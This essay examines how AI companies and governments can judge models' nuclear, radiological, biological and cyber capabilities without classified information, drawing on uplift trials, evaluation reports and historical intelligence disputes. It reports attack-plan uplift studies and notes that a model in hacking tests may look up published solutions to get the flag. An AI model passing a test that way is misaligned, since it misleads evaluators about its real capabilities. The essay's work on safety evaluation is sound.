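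The memory is also hard to reconcile with the written record. The National Security Archive, citing interviews with the designers, says they did not learn whether the design could work until after that last briefing. But according to Dobson and colleagues, the laboratory gave them the results of the hypothetical test in April 1967, before the briefings began. Perhaps those results left the question open. Even so, a single remark recalled more than 30 years later is weak evidence.

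Wellerstein argues that nobody outside government can tell from the censored summary report whether the design was any good. In his reading, only the designers express confidence in it, and the surviving parts of the critique suggest that they were too confident. His hunch is that the yield would have been no more than a few kilotons, "if anything", because three new PhDs would not have had enough of the necessary skills. A few kilotons would be within a factor of ten of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, so his hunch and Frank's remark could both be correct.

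Wellerstein wrote in 2012 that there was no evidence of success, before the government released the 1969 report with Frank's statement. That statement is some evidence, but it includes only the word "successful", not a yield. Wellerstein's warning against citing the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design still seems right, insofar as nobody has published the numbers.

| Evidence | What it would imply about uncleared judges |
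|---|---|
| **The laboratory's statement that the experiment succeeded** | The designers' yes-or-no verdict on their own work agreed with that of cleared specialists |
| **Frank's remark about Hiroshima, as Dobson remembered it** | They were right that the bomb would be highly destructive, but their predicted yield is secret, so nobody can say how accurate it was |
| **Wellerstein's reading of the censored report** | They were surer than their knowledge justified, so a cleared specialist should check an uncleared expert's claim that a design would work |

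The evidence best fits the view that the bomb would probably have exploded, but that its designers could not predict its yield well. A judgment like theirs might be good enough if a company's rule depends only on whether a model's answer could lead to a working weapon, but it would not be if the decision depended on the size of the explosion.

Even this favours uncleared judges, because the designers assessed only their own design, after working on it for years. A proper test of judgement would give uncleared physicists several designs by other people, some with hidden flaws, and compare their verdicts with the laboratory's.

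### Answers that an expert may not be free to keep

The laboratory gave all three physicists a Q clearance, which covers nuclear weapons information, although the experiment was meant to keep them away from secrets. Dobson and colleagues explain that the physicists needed it because most of what they would write would itself be Restricted Data. The physicists therefore worked inside the laboratory's fence and kept their work in classified notebooks. They still count as uncleared experts in judging what public knowledge allows, because the only classified documents they saw were those the experiment generated.

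The designers' briefing was legally secret, though someone joked that its classification level was "Unclassified-Restricted Data". When the Energy Department released the summary report, it withheld the entire bibliography of publicly available works that the designers had used.

An uncleared physicist who judges a model's answer about nuclear weapons needs a similar list, showing which public sources already contain each part of the answer, as a baseline. She may also have to do her own calculations to check the answer. If she gets them right, her notes may contain Restricted Data, even though she started from public sources and the model's answer.

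The Livermore physicists could lock their notebooks in a safe and discuss them with cleared colleagues after the experiment. An uncleared expert judging an AI model may not be free to keep her calculations on her own computer, send them to another panel member or publish them to justify her score. Skipping the calculations would avoid the problem but make her verdict less reliable. A company that tests its models' nuclear knowledge with unclassified material, as OpenAI has done, therefore has to consider what its experts might produce as well as what they are allowed to read.

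The *Progressive* case shows that the law's reach into private work of this kind is unsettled. According to the court's findings, reproduced on Justia, the dispute began when the magazine's managing editor asked the Energy Department to check the technical accuracy of Morland's article. The department replied that a significant portion of it was Restricted Data, and the government sued nine days after receiving the article. An uncleared expert who asks officials to check a private calculation may therefore lose the right to discuss it.

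According to a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal, the government maintained that even Morland's original work could be secret, under a principle it called "classified at birth". Two government reports with relevant information had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years, but that did not help the magazine. Officials had declassified them by mistake, and the judge ruled in a June 1979 order, also on Justia, that the mistake had not put them in the public domain. By that reasoning, an expert can find secret information in a public library and have no way of knowing it is secret.

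Mark and Scher recount that the government dropped the case after another newspaper published the information, so no higher court settled the matter. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the issue, and Mark and Scher know of no other case in which a court has directly addressed information that is classified from the moment it is created.

The rules now require a written decision for private information, which gives these experts some protection. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Can information generated by private entities*, the public notice of the decision does not have to reveal any details. A second physicist who later does the same calculation might read the notice and not realise that it applies to her.

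## AI evaluations made without classified information

The Livermore physicists had a weapons laboratory to check their answer. A company that tests an AI model without classified information has no equivalent check. It can ask experts to judge the model's output, but their opinions about a weapon may depend on facts they are not allowed to see. Or it can set a task whose outcome anyone can observe without a clearance, such as whether cells survive in a dish or whether a program gets into a locked computer.

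### Expert opinion on nuclear answers

In December 2024, OpenAI reported an evaluation of whether its model o1 could help someone make a radiological or nuclear weapon. Nine experts took part. Of the 42 rated conversations with the model, 32 received a final rating of Low and 10 received Medium. Four of the 42 were initially rated High. OpenAI said that it had used no classified information and that this limited what it could assess.

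The four changes matter because even one High rating would have made the result less reassuring. The changes may have been right, since an expert's first reaction to an alarming answer can be too strong. But both the original and final ratings relied on public knowledge, so nobody could check them against classified facts. The counts alone do not show whether the changes removed mistakes or introduced them.

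OpenAI explained the limit more fully when it tested deep research, a later system that browses the web. The test used 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and a harder set on expert and tacit knowledge, all unclassified. OpenAI concluded that deep research could not meaningfully help anyone develop a radiological or nuclear weapon, but said that OpenAI could not properly assess certain steps and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department.

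Tests like these become less informative as models improve. If a model fails questions about ordinary nuclear engineering, an expert without a clearance can conclude that it is unlikely to be much help in building a bomb. But when a model answers nearly all of them correctly, the expert learns little about whether it could help with the classified steps, because the test doesn't cover them.

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the categories it measures for every major release to "research categories", which need more study first. OpenAI cited the physical barriers to making a bomb and the secrecy of the knowledge involved, writing that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". The company still trains its models to refuse dangerous nuclear questions, tests the refusals, and plans to consult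 the US government about the risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices meet new Californian and European rules. It repeats OpenAI's earlier statement about classified study almost word for word, and its two upper tiers of CBRN capability describe only biological and chemical threats. Anthropic, which has had the NNSA test Claude, also considers nuclear risk hard for a private company to evaluate alone, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

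OpenAI responded to uncertainty about biological risks by adding protection, whereas uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to less routine measurement. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for High capability anyway. The physical barriers to building a nuclear weapon justify some of the difference, because a terrorist can't order plutonium from a laboratory supplier.

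The secrecy argument is much weaker for radiological weapons, which use materials that hospitals and industry handle routinely. OpenAI nevertheless grouped them with nuclear weapons, and gave nuclear research priority because a nuclear explosion would be far more severe. Its 2025 framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, which a radiological attack might not cause. But the 2026 framework includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By that standard, radiological weapons deserve closer study, which uncleared experts seem well placed to do.

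### Expert opinion on attack plans

Radiological weapons were also the only hazard for which Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, confirmed material uplift when experts graded their participants' attack plans.

The first day lasted six hours, and the crossover group came back for another four hours to revise their plans with the model. Gupta and colleagues measured how much the model helped with writing a plan from scratch by comparing the treatment group's plans, written with the model from the start, with all the first-day plans from the control and crossover groups, written without it. They measured help with revision by comparing the crossover group's plans before and after.

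Some of the improvement in the revision comparison may have come from extra time, because the crossover group had four more hours as well as the model, and no group revised its plans with only a search engine. Requiring a gain in both comparisons partly guards against this. For at least one hazard, the two comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions.

The table gives the size of each group and the average chance of success that experts assigned to plans made with the model's help. Success means mass casualties for the first three hazards and delivering stolen nuclear material for the nuclear scenario.

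| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control group** | 47 | 45 | 42 | 44 |
| **Treatment group** | 45 | 49 | 35 | 46 |
| **Crossover group** | 45 | 45 | 43 | 45 |
| **Chance of success, technical experts** | 11% | 2.6% | 21% | 8% |
| **Chance of success, operational experts** | 19% | 19.6% | 21% | 14% |
| **Threshold based on past cases** | 3% | 4% | 2% | 17% |
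| **Material uplift confirmed** | No | No | Yes | No |

Gupta and colleagues give a total of 527 people, but the groups add up to 531. They describe the radiological result as "slightly above" the threshold for material uplift, so the one confirmed effect was modest. Amazon still added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filter, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

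The two panels judged the same biological plans, but the operational experts rated mass casualties more than seven times as likely as the technical experts did. The panels' different professions can explain this gap without secrecy, because they probably noticed different obstacles. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure when they judged whether a plan was reliable enough to worry about. That is defensible, since one fatal flaw is enough to stop a plot, and a microbiologist may see one that a former detective misses.

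The choice did affect the result. At 2.6 per cent, the biological plans fell below the 4 per cent threshold for mass casualties, while the average of the two panels, about 11 per cent, would have been well above it. The threshold was also a matter of judgement. Of 89 biological plots in a database of past cases, none caused 100 casualties, so Gupta and colleagues used the four that caused at least 10. The nuclear threshold came from 23 known thefts or transfers of material, and the authorities recovered the material in 19 of them. That count omits thefts that nobody discovered and any that only intelligence agencies know about.

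### Who the experts were

Gupta and colleagues recruited 46 technical and 32 operational experts, but they give the total as 67 rather than 78. The figures agree if the same 11 people served as both the radiological and the nuclear experts, and according to the study, those two panels largely overlapped.

A technical expert needed a finished or nearly finished doctorate in the field, or specific expertise in CBRN weapons. For the radiological and nuclear panels, decades of technical work at a nuclear reactor also qualified. The criteria do not mention security clearances. Operational experts could qualify through long service in the military, intelligence or police, so some may once have held a clearance or even still had access to relevant files.

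The study is therefore good evidence that a company can reach a usable verdict without a classified evaluation, but weaker evidence about what people with only public knowledge can do. It would have been much more informative on this point if it had reported separate scores for experts with past or present clearances.

The nuclear scenario leaves out weapon design, the most secret part of the subject. Participants played a smuggler who had to acquire enough material for one weapon, move it across an international border and protect himself from radiation. Gupta and colleagues call acquisition and smuggling the main route to nuclear risk, which is reasonable for a lone criminal who could never enrich uranium himself.

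The finding of no material uplift therefore covers only smuggling, not whether the model could help someone design a weapon, check a design or turn the material into parts. A person with decades of experience running reactors would not necessarily know whether it could, because designing a bomb is a different job. The Livermore experiment tested only design, not how someone might obtain the material.

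### Outcomes that anyone can observe

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off.

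Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them. Instruments counted the living cells, read the DNA and measured how much virus a sample contained, so a biologist with a security clearance would have seen the same numbers.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, far too small to distinguish from chance.

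So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the low completion rates, they also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. With it, they estimated that access to AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a moderate hindrance, no effect, or more than a doubling. An increase much above 2.6 times looks unlikely for these tasks and models.

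Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. Sixty-nine per cent of the people with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the later tasks. Assembling DNA went less well, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

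Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, roughly twice the actual rate without AI and five times the actual rate with it. Specialists had also misjudged which steps were hard. They expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, but beginners found it much easier than anticipated. The trial as a whole was harder than a pilot and consultations with experts had suggested.

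These mistakes concerned ordinary laboratory work, so a lack of classified information probably did not cause them. The experts could also find out that they were wrong, unlike the graders of Gupta and colleagues' attack plans. Once the measurements are in, forecasters know how far off they were and can do better next time.

Researchers still have to make some decisions when they measure an observable outcome. Hong and colleagues had to choose how much virus counted as success, and after the trial they lowered that threshold to a fifth of the original because of limits in the materials they had supplied. They did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have been favouring one side. Anyone who prefers the original threshold can apply it to the measurements, whereas changing an expert's rating means asking the expert again.

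A smaller trial shows why the final measurement matters. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked 10 employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. All 10 could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1.

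Three people in the o1 group and one in the internet group finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. But a chemical analysis found the intended product in only three of the four o1 samples and two of the three internet samples. An observer who judged by the completed steps would therefore have counted two people as successes even though the analysis didn't detect the product in their samples.

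With five people in each group, one person's luck accounts for the final difference, so the trial provides almost no evidence about the size of the uplift. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which may have raised the success rate in both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the trial as a pilot, and its most useful findings are about how people used the models. In an early version with video and speech, the model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. An expert who read those instructions without seeing the machine might have rated them as clear and complete.

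### Success on a practice network

Computer attacks are easier to observe than biological ones because a tester can run a real attack on a network built for the purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a practice network of this kind, called a cyber range. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps. An assessor can count how many steps a model completes without knowing any government's secret techniques, and a model that found a method nobody had written down would still get credit for it.

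Splitting the attack into steps also gives more information than a single pass-or-fail result. If one model stops at step 10 and its successor at step 25, evaluators can see progress long before any model finishes. Hong and colleagues found the same advantage in the laboratory, where the AI group did better on intermediate steps but no better at the end.

A model's success on a test does not always show how it succeeded. In a common type of test, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI found that a model with web access may look up a published solution, in which case the correct flag is not evidence that it can hack. Partial solutions and discussions of similar puzzles are harder to spot and make the results harder to interpret.

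For deep research, OpenAI dealt with this by also calculating a generous score that included the doubtful attempts. Even by that score, none of the models it tested reached its threshold for High risk. Testers without clearances can use the same approach in other fields. If the most pessimistic reading of the evidence leads to the same verdict, the unresolved details do not affect the decision.

Results on a range may not carry over to a real target. If the range has no defenders watching for intruders, a noisy attack will succeed there but fail against a well-guarded company. Professional testers know how ordinary companies defend themselves, so they can judge much of this difference without a clearance. They are less able to judge it for a power station or military network whose weaknesses are classified. The 32 steps show that the model can carry out a long attack, but someone with access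 to the classified information has to judge whether such a target would resist it.

### From a harmless task to a dangerous one

In biology, researchers test novices on harmless proxy tasks because the field has no equivalent of the isolated networks on which novices can practice real cyberattacks. Researchers can learn from these tasks whether novices have the general laboratory skills, but not whether they could carry out the steps that only the dangerous work requires.

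Suppose that a dangerous project consists of steps it shares with the harmless task and some extra steps of its own. If success at one does not affect the chance of success at the other, then:

chance of success = chance on the shared steps × chance on the extra steps

A proxy trial measures only the steps that the proxy task shares with the real one. For example, a model might double a novice's chance of completing those steps, from 10 to 20 per cent, when the novice has a 5 per cent chance of completing the real task's extra steps unaided. If the model does not help with the extra steps, the overall chance rises from 0.5 to 1 per cent. If it also raises the chance of completing them to 15 per cent, the overall chance rises to 3 per cent, six times the original. The proxy trial would show the same doubling in both cases.

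In Gupta and colleagues' biological scenario, the extra steps included getting the materials, turning the agent into a weapon, releasing it and avoiding arrest. Hong and colleagues' trial covered none of these. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Such a trial therefore can't show that a model is safe if the result is null, or that a novice could carry out an attack if the result is positive.

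Results on computer-based tasks may carry over even less well than laboratory results. *LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks* (2026), which Gupta and colleagues cite, reports that models made 57 novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks. Hong and colleagues' estimate for laboratory tasks was 1.4 times. The tasks and measures differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about treating a good score on computer-based tasks as a good result in the laboratory.

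Romero-Severson and colleagues say that a proxy must be safe even if participants make mistakes. It should also resemble something a plausible attacker would do, using the equipment that attacker would have. And it should be hard enough that few people succeed without AI, because a model cannot add much if nearly everyone succeeds anyway. Their own task was too easy, while Hong and colleagues' core tasks were so hard that almost nobody in either group finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that finding a task that is both realistic and suitably difficult would take an immense amount of testing with volunteers.

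Safeguards can also weaken the comparison. A publicly sold model may answer questions about a harmless virus but refuse the same questions about a dangerous one, so a proxy trial with that model could overstate the help available to an attacker. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by using models without safety filters. Their trial was therefore closer to a measure of the models' capabilities than of the help customers would get.

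Judging whether a proxy is realistic takes expertise, and different experts know different parts of the answer. Civilian scientists who work lawfully with dangerous pathogens can say, without a clearance, how much harder the pathogens are to grow and handle than their harmless relatives. A cleared specialist who can read an old weapons programme's records may know which later steps trained staff failed at, or which were easier than the open literature suggests. That specialist could tell the designers of a trial if they are testing the wrong step.

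Those records predate AI models, however, and the laboratory trials cover only harmless tasks with models that are now outdated. As a result, nobody has observed how much a current model helps a novice with the later steps. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences. Researchers could address that concern with an updated trial, which would require only public knowledge and an ordinary laboratory.

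A proxy for nuclear weapons is much harder to find. Researchers can test whether people can machine metal or plan a shipment, but no harmless experiment shows whether a particular design would explode. Calculations are the nearest substitute, but as the Livermore physicists found, they can take years to do well and may produce Restricted Data.

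## Which way each group errs

Not knowing a secret can lead an expert to either underestimate or overestimate a hazard. The outside baker's estimate for the malt syrup, for example, was too low if the bakery really uses it and too high if the model invented it.

An uncleared expert will underestimate the hazard if a secret programme found an easier way to do a step that the open literature treats as hard. In the earlier example of a four-step project, a shortcut that raised the chance of success on the hard step from 5 to 50 per cent would raise the beginner's chance of finishing from about 3.6 to 36 per cent, but an expert who does not recognise the shortcut will still say 3.6. She will overestimate the hazard if the model recommends a plausible route that a weapons programme tried for years and abandoned, and the record of that failure is classified.

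A cleared specialist may know about both the shortcut and the failure, but he relies on reports that few people are allowed to read, so a mistake in one can last a long time. He may also treat whatever is classified as dangerous. Officials keep things secret for other reasons too, such as protecting a source, and the Energy Department withheld even the list of public works that the Livermore physicists had used. If he recognises a classified fact in a model's answer, he may mark the answer as alarming even when the fact is in a textbook or of little use to anyone. He may also pass a dangerous answer because it describes a method that his government never tried and that is therefore missing from his files.

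These are only reasons to expect errors. Four disputes that have since been at least partly settled give some idea of which errors people make.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US agencies came to believe that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. Such a leak would suggest that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty against biological weapons. The agencies had satellite images, intercepted signals and second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified records.

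The best-known sceptic, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, had a security clearance. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he says that in 1963 he held a Top Secret clearance and a Q clearance for nuclear weapons. Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, a New York Times profile, mentions his "long-held" top secret clearance. In 1980 the CIA invited him to its headquarters to work on the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and according to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence*, he believes he saw everything that the agency's lead analyst saw, including reports from human sources. He was therefore a cleared specialist who disagreed with other cleared people about the same files. The public could not judge who was right because, as Meselson wrote before the case was settled, the American evidence and its evaluation remained largely classified.

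Meselson's doubts came mainly from the incubation period given in textbooks. As he explains in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, anthrax was supposed to appear in five to seven days, but people had fallen ill over about six weeks. A passing cloud of spores should have made all its victims ill within a week or so, while bad meat, the Soviet explanation, can sit in a refrigerator and go on infecting people. An admiral at the US arms control agency also thought the Soviet explanation might be right. An American academic who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time reported noticing nothing unusual, which added to Meselson's doubts.

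The government's analysts had the same problem with the dates, but they proposed that the early victims had inhaled spores and the later ones had eaten meat from contaminated cattle. Meselson pointed out that nobody had produced evidence of intestinal anthrax and concluded that the agencies' sources were unreliable. By 1988 he was calling the Soviet account "completely plausible", and in 1989 he testified in the Senate that the evidence supported it, as Wampler and Blanton recount. He now says he had no great belief either way, which is hard to reconcile with that testimony.

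No one could check until the Soviet Union collapsed. Meselson and the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin took a team to the city in 1992 and returned in 1993. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the first week of April. Sixty had probably been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running downwind from Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. In the days before people began to fall ill, the wind had blown along that line only on Monday 2 April. That day, a group of army reservists started classes next door to the laboratory, and some of them later caught anthrax.

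If everyone inhaled the spores on that Monday, the slowest fatal case took 43 days to appear. That was longer than the textbooks allowed, but experiments on monkeys, published in journals in the 1950s and 1960s, had found incubation periods of up to about 90 days. These results were in the open literature throughout, and they would have removed Meselson's main objection and made it unnecessary for the government to propose a second wave of poisoning from meat.

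The team settled the question without American secrets, using gravestones, doorstep interviews, pathologists' notes, a commercial satellite photograph and weather records from the local airport. Their list of the dead did come from KGB records, but the Russian government had compiled it to pay compensation to the families. For a decade, they had lacked permission to visit. Meselson had part of the answer in 1980, when he worked out from a Soviet veterinary article that four of the affected villages lay in a straight line, but he thought then that a highway might be the reason.

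The size of the release is still in dispute. Meselson and colleagues put it at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, depending on which animal experiments they relied on. An accident in permitted defensive research could conceivably release that much. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kilograms, and a 1981 Army document gave tens of kilograms, to account for the large number of deaths. Part of the difference probably comes from inflated casualty reports, since a US Air Force summary gave estimates of up to 2,000 dead. But veterans of weapons programmes also rejected Meselson's figure. William Patrick, who had spent over 30 years in American biological weapons research, said that he and other experts "hooted" at it. Ken Alibek, a defector who had been a deputy head of the Soviet programme, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Secret experience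 might well matter on a question like this. Some Russian officials denied that there was an accident at all, at least as late as 1998.

The agencies were right about the source, and Meselson, who had access to their evidence, underestimated the hazard. But the agencies overestimated the deaths and, according to Wampler and Blanton, understated the size of the whole Soviet programme. A single secret service can therefore both overestimate and underestimate the danger from the same country.

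### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused Soviet-backed forces of attacking villagers and guerrillas in Laos and Cambodia with trichothecenes, toxins that moulds produce. Refugees described a yellow substance falling like rain from aircraft. The US government listed some 400 alleged attacks. It had samples of the substance and a university laboratory's reports of toxins in those samples and in victims' blood and urine.

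Meselson again led the critics, but this time his clearance helped him less. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) relies heavily on documents that the government began releasing in 1986. Meselson and Robinson learned the conclusions of the government's own field investigators only from declassified telegrams. This suggests that Meselson's clearance did not give him access to those documents, which put him in much the same position as an uncleared expert.

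In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. The American officials in charge of the investigation maintained their accusation against the Soviets. At a press briefing, one of them called the sample a "very clever, clever mixture", and they said the Soviets had probably added the pollen to keep the toxin in the lungs.

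Scientists then refuted this theory without needing classified information. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A Soviet factory would be unlikely to produce such spots. Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied bees in Thailand, identified the spots as bee faeces from a description over the telephone. He and Meselson went to Thailand in 1984 and watched wild honeybees, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. Chinese scientists had described the same phenomenon in 1977, after villagers in Jiangsu province mistook it for poison from aircraft, but nobody working on the allegations noticed their article until 1983.

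The bees explain the spots but not the toxins, and the secret evidence for the toxins was weaker than the public case suggested. A US Army laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples, including one in which the university laboratory had reported high levels. British, French and Swedish defence laboratories found none either. The university laboratory had worked for years with large amounts of the same toxins, so Meselson and Robinson suspect contamination. When the field investigators re-interviewed refugees, some withdrew or changed their stories. In 1985 the investigators told Washington that the information about Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support any conclusion. A retired CIA officer later wrote that he and his colleagues had questioned hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers without hearing of anything like yellow rain, and that the agency's analysts disliked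 the answer.

People with security clearances disagreed, and classification hid their disagreement from everyone else. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reports that the administration was still repeating the charge that year. No administration had withdrawn it by 2008, according to Meselson and Robinson.

The cause of Yellow Rain is still disputed. In *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, Katz and Singer reviewed 8,529 declassified pages and judged that the evidence "strongly supports" the use of chemical or biological weapons, but they did not reach a definitive verdict. They consider the testimony from before 1983 more reliable than the later interviews, because refugees had by then learned that claiming to be victims had advantages. They also note that bees cannot account for the reports from Afghanistan, and that some samples contained toxin without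 pollen. Katz was a consultant to the State Department, and people on both sides had already taken part in the argument or worked for others who had.

One of their disagreements is over whether any control samples, taken from people who had not been attacked, tested positive. Katz and Singer report that none did. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 internal Army intelligence report that lists 24 positive results among 146 controls. Katz and Singer also give the number 146, but as the number of alleged victims tested, 26 of whom tested positive. The two accounts may be describing the same people under different labels. If so, whether the central laboratory evidence supports or undermines the charge depends on which label is correct, and somebody would have to audit the original records to find out.

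On balance, Meselson and Robinson have the stronger case, because defence laboratories in four countries looked for the toxin and could not find it. The government overestimated the hazard for years. The mistake lasted because officials relied on reports that outsiders could not examine and did not consult a bee expert.

### A cipher with unexplained tables

The argument over the Data Encryption Standard (DES) resembles judging a model's answer more than those two disputes do, because it was about how well a design worked rather than what a government had done. DES was a method of scrambling data that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, had reviewed it in private. Anyone could read the full method, including eight tables that replace one group of bits with another, but IBM and the NSA kept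 the reasons for the tables secret.

Academic cryptographers had two worries. They feared that the NSA had planted a weakness in the tables that only it could use, and they thought the key was too short. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 million billion, possible keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University argued in 1977 that a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second, could test them all in about a day:

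2⁵⁶ ÷ (1,000,000 × 1,000,000) ≈ 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours

They put the cost at about $20 million, which a large government could easily afford. Officials replied that such a machine was not yet practical.

The critics were wrong about the tables. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a technique that encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and compares the results. It broke several other ciphers, but DES resisted it remarkably well, and most changes to the tables made DES weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that IBM had known of the technique by 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publishing the design criteria would have revealed the attack. The critics had overestimated the hazard because they didn't know about the technique,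 which public researchers took about 16 years to rediscover.

Diffie and Hellman were right that the DES key was too short, and they had needed only arithmetic and a fair idea of chip prices to see it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. A declassified NSA history later showed that the agency had pressed for a 48-bit key, which anyone could have searched 256 times faster, and that the 56-bit key was a compromise. It is still not publicly known whether the NSA ever built a machine like the one Diffie and Hellman described. Officials who called the key safe may have underestimated the danger, or they may have known the key was weak and wanted it that way.

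Reading the same document, these people were right about the key length and wrong about the tables, because only the tables involved a secret technique. An uncleared expert is in a much stronger position if she can tell which of her conclusions depend on techniques she doesn't know.

### Aluminium tubes

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy about 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded they were parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were poorly suited to that purpose and matched a small artillery rocket Iraq already made. Both sides held clearances and could see much the same intelligence.

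The CIA's view prevailed in the official estimate of October 2002. Most agencies supported it, but the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The public version said that some specialists disagreed but did not reveal that these included the government's own centrifuge experts. A reader without a clearance could learn of the dispute but not which side had the expertise. But David Albright, a physicist and former weapons inspector who ran a small research institute in Washington, said publicly in September 2002 that the tubes did not prove what officials claimed, partly because he had talked to some of the dissenters.

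International inspectors went to the Iraqi factories and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence that the aluminum tubes were for anything except rockets. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons, reached the same conclusion. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the intelligence available before the war had also pointed to rockets. Some questions remain, because Iraq had asked for tighter tolerances than such rockets seemed to need, and the explanations for this rest largely on what Iraqi engineers said afterwards.

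The agencies had also consulted badly informed experts. The Army's specialists in ground weapons advised that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets, but a presidential commission found in 2005 that these specialists, despite their clearances, had lacked basic information about comparable rockets. Even the Energy Department, which was right about the tubes, wrongly agreed on other grounds that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme.

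### Why settled cases mislead

The disputes, separated by question, contain seven errors. The last column of the table is a judgement about whether the people who made each error would have avoided it with access to more classified US government information.

| Question | Who erred | Direction | Would more secret information have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the Sverdlovsk outbreak** | Meselson, with access | Underestimate | No, the missing fact was in old journals |
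| **Deaths at Sverdlovsk** | US agencies | Overestimate | No, they needed to visit the city |
| **Yellow rain** | US government, on most of the evidence | Overestimate | Partly, since some officials had contrary reports and discounted them |
| **DES tables** | Uncleared critics | Overestimate | Yes |
| **DES key length** | Officials who defended it, unless they knew better | Underestimate | No, arithmetic was enough |
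| **Purpose of the tubes** | CIA and most other agencies | Overestimate | No, the correct answer was already in the estimate |
| **Iraq's nuclear programme** | Most agencies, including the Energy Department | Overestimate | Probably not |

These disputes are a biased sample, so the table cannot show that secrets rarely matter or that cleared specialists are alarmists. An argument about a secret becomes public only if somebody leaks, declassifies or stumbles on the answer. When a cleared specialist dismisses an uncleared colleague's alarming theory for good but secret reasons, the open literature contains no record of it. The same is true when an agency correctly judges a shipment harmless. Much of the declassified record comes from government inquiries into failures, so the table probably over-represents both cleared specialists' mistakes and overestimates that led to a war or a diplomatic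 quarrel.

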